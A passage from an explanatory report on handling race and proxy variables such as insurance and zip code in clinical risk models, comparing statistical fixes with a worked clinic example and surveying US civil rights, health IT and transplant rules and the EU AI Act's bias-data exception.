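The panel's rule gives the opposite result for a score that ranks kidney candidates by expected survival. If adding race moved Black candidates down the list, it would widen a disparity, so the rule would count against including race even if doing so improved calibration. A white candidate could object that the panel values accuracy only when it helps someone else. The panel answers that prediction and fair allocation are separate tasks, and that the public should help decide how to balance principles when they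 conflict.

### Race as a check

Another option is to leave race out of the formula but use it to check for errors. Licoppe and colleagues lean towards this after studying emergency admissions, where adding race lowered the predictions for Black patients and might have reproduced unequal treatment. With this approach, patients who differ only in race get the same estimate, and a hospital can still discover that its model underestimates one group's risk.

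Developers should at least do this check. In their review of clinical algorithms, Coots and colleagues note that the developers of the race-free formula for vaginal birth after caesarean did not report its accuracy by racial group.

A rule that allows race only for checking causes a problem when the check finds an error that can't be corrected without using race. In the invented clinic, an auditor would find that the model underestimates Black patients' risk by 3.5 percentage points on average. If the hospital has no better data on the causes, the rule would require it to leave that error in place.

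### Removing only the borrowed weight

Pope and Sydnor propose a compromise in which race is used to build the model but not to distinguish between patients. In *Impartial Predictive Modeling and the Use of Proxy Variables*, Johnson (2016) also finds that removing the effects of proxies requires data on the protected characteristic.

The method has two steps. First, the researchers fit the model with race, so that insurance doesn't pick up any of race's effect. In the clinic, this gives:

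risk = 0.10 + 0.02X + 0.06R

Then they replace R with its average for all patients. Of the 200 patients, 70 are Black, so the average is 0.35:

prediction = 0.10 + 0.02X + 0.06 × 0.35 = 0.121 + 0.02X

The prediction is 0.141 for everyone with public insurance and 0.121 for everyone with private insurance. Insurance again has its own weight of 0.02, without the extra 0.018 it had as a proxy for race.

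| Model | Prediction, public insurance | Prediction, private insurance | Average error, Black patients | Average error, white patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without race | 15.0% | 11.2% | 3.5 points too low | 1.9 points too high |
| Pope and Sydnor | 14.1% | 12.1% | 3.9 points too low | 2.1 points too high |
| Without race or insurance | 13.1% | 13.1% | 4.3 points too low | 2.3 points too high |
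| With race | 18.0% if Black, 12.0% if white | 16.0% if Black, 10.0% if white | None | None |

The method makes the underprediction for Black patients slightly worse, because the borrowed weight had been correcting a little of it. The predictions had also been right on average for each type of insurance, but are now 0.9 points too low for public insurance and 0.9 points too high for private.

In return, Pope and Sydnor's method weights insurance correctly. Suppose one patient has public insurance and no diabetes, and another has private insurance and diabetes. Suppose also that diabetes adds 3 percentage points to the risk and is unrelated to race and insurance. The model without race puts the first patient's risk at 15.0% and the second's at 14.2%. Pope and Sydnor's method puts them at 14.1% and 15.1%, which is the right order if the two patients are of the same race.

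Adding insurance to the clinic's model without race reduces its squared error. The method also keeps about three-quarters of that reduction, while excluding insurance would lose all of it.

The result depends on which average the researchers use. Coots and colleagues also averaged over race, but used the racial mix among people with the same other characteristics. In the clinic, that mix is 50% Black for public insurance and 20% for private, which gives 15.0% and 11.2% again. Their method shows what is lost by leaving out race, but it doesn't remove the weight that insurance gets as a proxy for race.

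### Matching the repair to the error

Pope and Sydnor's method suits a hospital that wants to stop a useful variable from standing in for race. The hospital needs reliable data on race to fit the model, and it has to accept larger errors for some groups. The method also can't separate the effect of insurance from the effect of income or anything else the model leaves out.

Dropping a suspect variable makes sense if the variable has no connection of its own to the outcome, like the word "Baptist" in a nurse's note. Dropping a variable like insurance loses information about the outcome, and it may not remove much information about race, because other inputs can also reveal race. Velichkovska and colleagues could predict race from vital signs alone.

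Recalibrating by group corrects predictions that are too high or too low for a whole group. In the clinic, this would add 3.5 points for every Black patient and subtract 1.9 for every white patient. The average for each group would be right, but the gap between public and private insurance would still be 3.8 points instead of 2. Correcting that gap as well would reproduce the model with race. Recalibration therefore has the same drawbacks as including race, and the law may limit it. It also requires enough patients in each group. In a ranking by expected survival, it would move Black candidates down.

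None of these methods helps if the model predicts the wrong outcome. When an algorithm predicts cost instead of illness, adding race or recalibrating by group can make it better at reproducing unequal spending. The remedy is to train it to predict illness, but the hospital has to find a measure of illness that is equally good for every group, and it may have to accept less accurate predictions of cost.

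Measuring the missing cause, such as late referral, is the only remedy that can correct the predictions without using race. Finding the cause and measuring it in every patient takes time and money. If the problem is poor records, better records would also correct the predictions without race, though using race can partly make up for the poor records in the meantime.

Researchers may disagree on whether measuring cystatin C makes race unnecessary in estimates of kidney function. Manski and colleagues cite a study in which race added nothing to the estimates once the formula included cystatin C. In Medical Xpress (2023), Basu describes research in which leaving out race increased the differences in error between racial groups, even with cystatin C.

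A calculator for urinary infections in young children shows how race can be replaced. Doctors use it to estimate a feverish child's risk of infection, and they recommend collecting urine by catheter if the risk is 2% or more. The 2018 version included whether the child was Black. In 2020, the developers kept race but added an alert for cases where it changed the result. In 2022, they replaced race with the child's history of infections and how long the fever had lasted.

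*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2018 and 2022 versions. The 2022 version came significantly closer to equal opportunity, meaning it detected infections at more similar rates in Black children and other children. Of 112 Black children, 27 newly qualified for a catheter and seven no longer did. Of 180 other children, eight newly qualified and 35 no longer did. Because this is a diagnostic model, the result is a counterexample to Basu's claim about "any diagnostic model", at least when developers have something better to replace race with.

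The new version changed the decision for about a quarter of the children, but expected outcomes barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The gap in outcomes between Black children and others fell by about half, from 0.015 to 0.007. Anderson and colleagues report that this reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.44), which is hard to reconcile with the small standard deviation they give for the change. They also based the value of each outcome on what an insurer or patient would pay for the care, so the analysis may miss much of how a catheter or an untreated infection affects a child.

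## What does the law require of tools that work through proxies?

American civil rights law distinguishes between treating people differently because of their race (disparate treatment) and using a neutral rule that hurts one racial group more than another (disparate impact). Most proxies in clinical models raise the problem of disparate impact. Since 2025 the federal government has been removing disparate impact from its regulations, but it has left in place a 2024 rule on the tools doctors use to make decisions.

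### Different treatment and unequal effects

A race coefficient treats people differently on its face, because two patients whose records differ only in race get different results. A proxy can also count as disparate treatment if someone chose it for its link with race. A hospital that rejected candidates from certain zip codes because it wanted fewer Black patients would be discriminating intentionally, even if its forms never mentioned race. The Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that discriminatory intent means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it.

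Another hospital might use the same zip codes because they predict graft loss. Its rule is neutral, so a patient would have to challenge its effects. In a typical disparate impact case, the patient first shows that the rule harms one racial group more than others. The hospital must then show that the rule serves a legitimate purpose, and the patient can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less harm. A patient would have had a good case against the algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness, because its makers could have reduced the harm by choosing a different label.

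Neither a case about intent nor a case about effects depends on how much of an input's weight comes from race. In the invented clinic, nobody chose the extra 0.018 in insurance's weight, so it is poor evidence of intent. A court looking at effects would ask who was disadvantaged and whether the hospital could have avoided it.

### The rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new regulations under Section 1557, including 45 CFR 92.210, which covers "patient care decision support tools". The text is in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* on eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations.

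The rule applies to anyone who receives HHS funding for a health programme, which includes nearly every American hospital. It also applies to HHS itself and the insurance exchanges set up under the Act. It does not cover a software company without such funding, so a hospital that buys a biased model is responsible for how it uses the model. Whether the rule covers the national transplant network is less clear. Contractors run the network for the government, and the rule's definition of federal assistance excludes procurement contracts, but the rule does cover programmes that HHS administers.

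The definition of a tool is broad. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that it includes paper triage flowcharts as well as software, if they support clinical decisions that affect patient care. A psychosocial score that helps a committee decide whom to list would probably qualify.

The rule has three parts:

- A hospital must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
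- It has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" race or another protected characteristic.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The rule doesn't define "reasonable efforts". When HHS issued it, HHS said it would consider a hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. A large transplant centre that built its own model would therefore have to do more than a small clinic using a standard calculator. The rule does not ban race as an input or require tools to pass a test of calibration or equal opportunity.

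The duty to identify tools does not seem to extend to a model merely because it uses insurance or zip codes, since neither measures race in the ordinary sense. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model. Some area-level indices, such as the Social Vulnerability Index, are harder to classify because they partly measure the race of a patient's neighbours but not the patient's own.

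The wording may still cover most race-neutral models, because age is also a protected characteristic and almost every transplant model uses it. Once a hospital has identified a tool because of its age input, it must reduce "the risk of discrimination resulting from the tool's use", and that phrase does not limit the duty to age discrimination. Read literally, the rule would require the hospital to look for racial bias in the EPTS score because the score uses age. HHS might well reject such a broad reading.

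Hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the second and third parts. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down portions of the 2024 regulations, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. In June 2026 HHS confirmed in the Federal Register that the other provisions remain in force, including the rule on decision support tools.

HHS can enforce the rule by investigating complaints, seeking voluntary agreements and ultimately cutting off funding. According to ADA News' *How can providers minimize discrimination in AI?*, HHS's Office for Civil Rights sent a letter on 10 January 2025 explaining how to use AI tools without breaking it. The administration changed ten days later, and by that spring the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* was warning that HHS had removed several compliance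 resources from the web and that its enforcement plans had become less clear.

The office's press releases from March to May 2026 cover subjects such as ransomware, disability rights and religious conscience. The office could be investigating clinical tools without having announced it. It has applied Section 1557 to race elsewhere. In September, HHS (2026) announced that Duke's medical school had violated both Section 1557 and Title VI, the older civil rights law on race, in its admissions.

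### The retreat from disparate impact

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money. For decades, federal agencies' regulations under Title VI also prohibited neutral rules with discriminatory effects (disparate impact). In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court decided that private individuals could not sue to enforce that part of the regulations, so patients with a disparate impact claim under Title VI depended on the government to pursue it. The Court also said that Title VI itself "prohibits only intentional discrimination". One agency quoted that line in the Federal Register in April 2026 to justify changing its own rules.

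In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI regulations that December, and HHS did the same in July 2026. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) describes three of the provisions HHS deleted. One prohibited methods with discriminatory effects. Another required organisations that had discriminated in the past to act to overcome the results. The third let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately.

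HHS argues that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to balance their numbers by race to avoid trouble. It will still consider statistical disparities "along with other evidence" when it investigates intentional discrimination, so an audit that finds a racial gap still has some legal significance. Critics think intent is too hard to prove. NHeLP, a health law advocacy group, said that the Justice Department's rule left "a profound enforcement gap" and that the public had no chance to comment on it.

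HHS also skipped the usual public comment period. *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (Mitropoulos and Hildonen, 2026) predicts legal challenges to a parallel education rule, particularly because it was also issued without one. The HHS rule is open to the same objection.

It isn't clear how the change affects Section 1557. LeadingAge describes the change as limited to Title VI. But the Section 1557 regulations require hospitals to follow the specific prohibitions in HHS's Title VI regulations, which no longer include a ban on discriminatory effects. According to the eCFR text, the list of specific prohibitions does not limit the general ban on discrimination, so a patient could argue that unequal effects are still covered.

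A practical argument also supports that view. A formula has no intentions, so if discrimination had to be intentional, the duty to reduce the risk of discrimination from a tool would cover little beyond race coefficients and deliberately chosen proxies.

Patients may be able to raise these questions in court themselves. CHLPI (2025), a health law centre, reports that most legal experts think Section 1557 allows private lawsuits. Courts have disagreed about whether such lawsuits can rest on unequal effects alone. State laws can offer more protection, since the federal regulations don't override them.

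In principle, the narrower idea of discrimination gives stronger grounds for objecting to race coefficients than to proxies. Paula Stannard, director of HHS's Office for Civil Rights, said in July 2026 that civil rights laws "protect Americans as individuals". A formula that changes a patient's result because of her race fits badly with that principle, but one that changes it because of her zip code may not conflict with it at all.

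### What vendors must disclose

A hospital can't look for proxies in a model if it doesn't know the inputs. The federal HTI-1 rule requires developers of certified health software to supply details of the predictive tools that come with it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of these details, including a tool's purpose, its training and test data, and whether it uses demographic data or social determinants of health. Developers had to provide this information in plain language by the end of 2024. The requirement covers social variables that the Section 1557 duty to identify tools might miss. It doesn't apply to models that hospitals build for themselves. A hospital also can't tell how much racial information insurance carries just from knowing that a model uses it.

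HHS's health technology office has proposed abolishing these disclosures, which it calls AI "model cards". The proposal, HTI-5, would also remove 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying health software and revise seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) set a comment deadline of 27 February 2026, and in late August the office's website still presented HTI-5 as a proposal.

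If HHS adopts the proposal, hospitals will still have to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that measure race, but vendors will no longer have to tell them what the tools contain. A large hospital could demand the information in its contract, but a small one might have to rely on whatever the vendor publishes.

### The transplant rule

A federal regulation, 42 CFR part 121, governs national organ allocation and dates from around 2000. It requires allocation policies to rest on sound medical judgement and to seek the best use of donated organs. The policies must also be designed to avoid wasted organs and futile transplants, and to promote patients' access to transplantation. Priority should depend as far as possible on objective, measurable medical criteria.

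These requirements do not set a formula for fairness. In the example with 900 organs, a policymaker could defend giving organs to the candidates with the highest chance of success as the best use of them, or defend equalizing opportunity as a way to promote access.

The regulation is more specific about socioeconomic inequities. It requires the network's board to develop policies that reduce them, including by ensuring that hospitals list patients regardless of their ability to pay, and to reform allocation policies based on their cumulative effect on those inequities. A score that moved poor candidates down the list would be hard to reconcile with these requirements, even if it predicted survival accurately.

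Allocation also must not depend on where a candidate lives or is listed, except as far as the medical and efficiency aims require. This provision was meant to address regional differences in waiting time, which were large, but a deprivation index that uses a candidate's zip code might also conflict with it.

### Europe's exception for sensitive data

American hospitals routinely record race and can use it to audit a model. European data protection law prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, created an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and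 delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use them.

The exception rests on the argument that finding racial bias requires data on race. It doesn't oblige hospitals to collect the data, and many European health records contain none. Nor does it make a formula with different results for different ethnic groups lawful under equality law.

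### When a hospital finds an error

Suppose an American hospital puts patients on its kidney transplant list only if a race-neutral model predicts at least a 70% chance that they will survive five years after a transplant. An audit finds that among patients with a predicted chance of 68%, the true chance is 74% for Black patients and 67% for white patients, so the hospital is turning away Black patients who meet its own standard.

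The hospital must not use the model to keep Black patients off the list. If the model uses age, the literal reading of Section 1557 would also require reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of racial discrimination, and ignoring the audit would be hard to defend as reasonable. Medicare separately requires transplant programmes to have written selection criteria that ensure a fair and non-discriminatory distribution of organs. The hospital must also follow national allocation policy, including the ban on race-based kidney function equations, so it can't compensate by moving Black candidates up the waiting list.

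A program using the model has several options that treat every candidate alike. It can stop using the model, stop treating 70% as a strict cut-off, or look for a missing cause, such as late referral, and add it to the model for everyone. It could also lower the cut-off to 64%. If the model's errors are the same size at 64% as at 70%, this would admit Black candidates whose true chance is 70%, but also white candidates whose true chance is only 63%.

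Adding six points to every Black candidate's estimate would fix the underprediction more precisely, but its legality is uncertain. The hospital could argue that it was correcting a mistake and holding everyone to the same 70% standard. An opponent could reply that two candidates with identical records would get different scores because of their race. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions and warned institutions against doing indirectly what they may not do directly. If a court extended the case's test to clinical predictions, it would ask whether the hospital had a compelling reason and no workable race-neutral alternative. The Title VI provision on special consideration might have helped the hospital, but HHS has deleted it. The Section 1557 regulations still allow voluntary steps to overcome barriers to participation,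 but only "nondiscriminatory" ones.

Pope and Sydnor's method may be safer, because patients with the same record get the same score, but it could make this error worse.

Adding a new proxy also has risks. A hospital that picks a neighbourhood variable because it predicts survival has a clinical reason. If the hospital tried dozens of variables and kept the one that led to the most Black candidates being listed, an investigator could call that intentional discrimination. King & Spalding's *HHS Enforcement Restructuring Signals Compliance Risks* advises institutions to record their reasons for any admissions or hiring criteria that might look "race-based or proxy-based", and the same precaution makes sense for a transplant model.

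If the hospital's audit finds the error and the hospital does nothing, the audit report could become evidence in an investigation of intentional discrimination. A hospital that never checked would have no such report, but it might have failed in its duty to make reasonable efforts.
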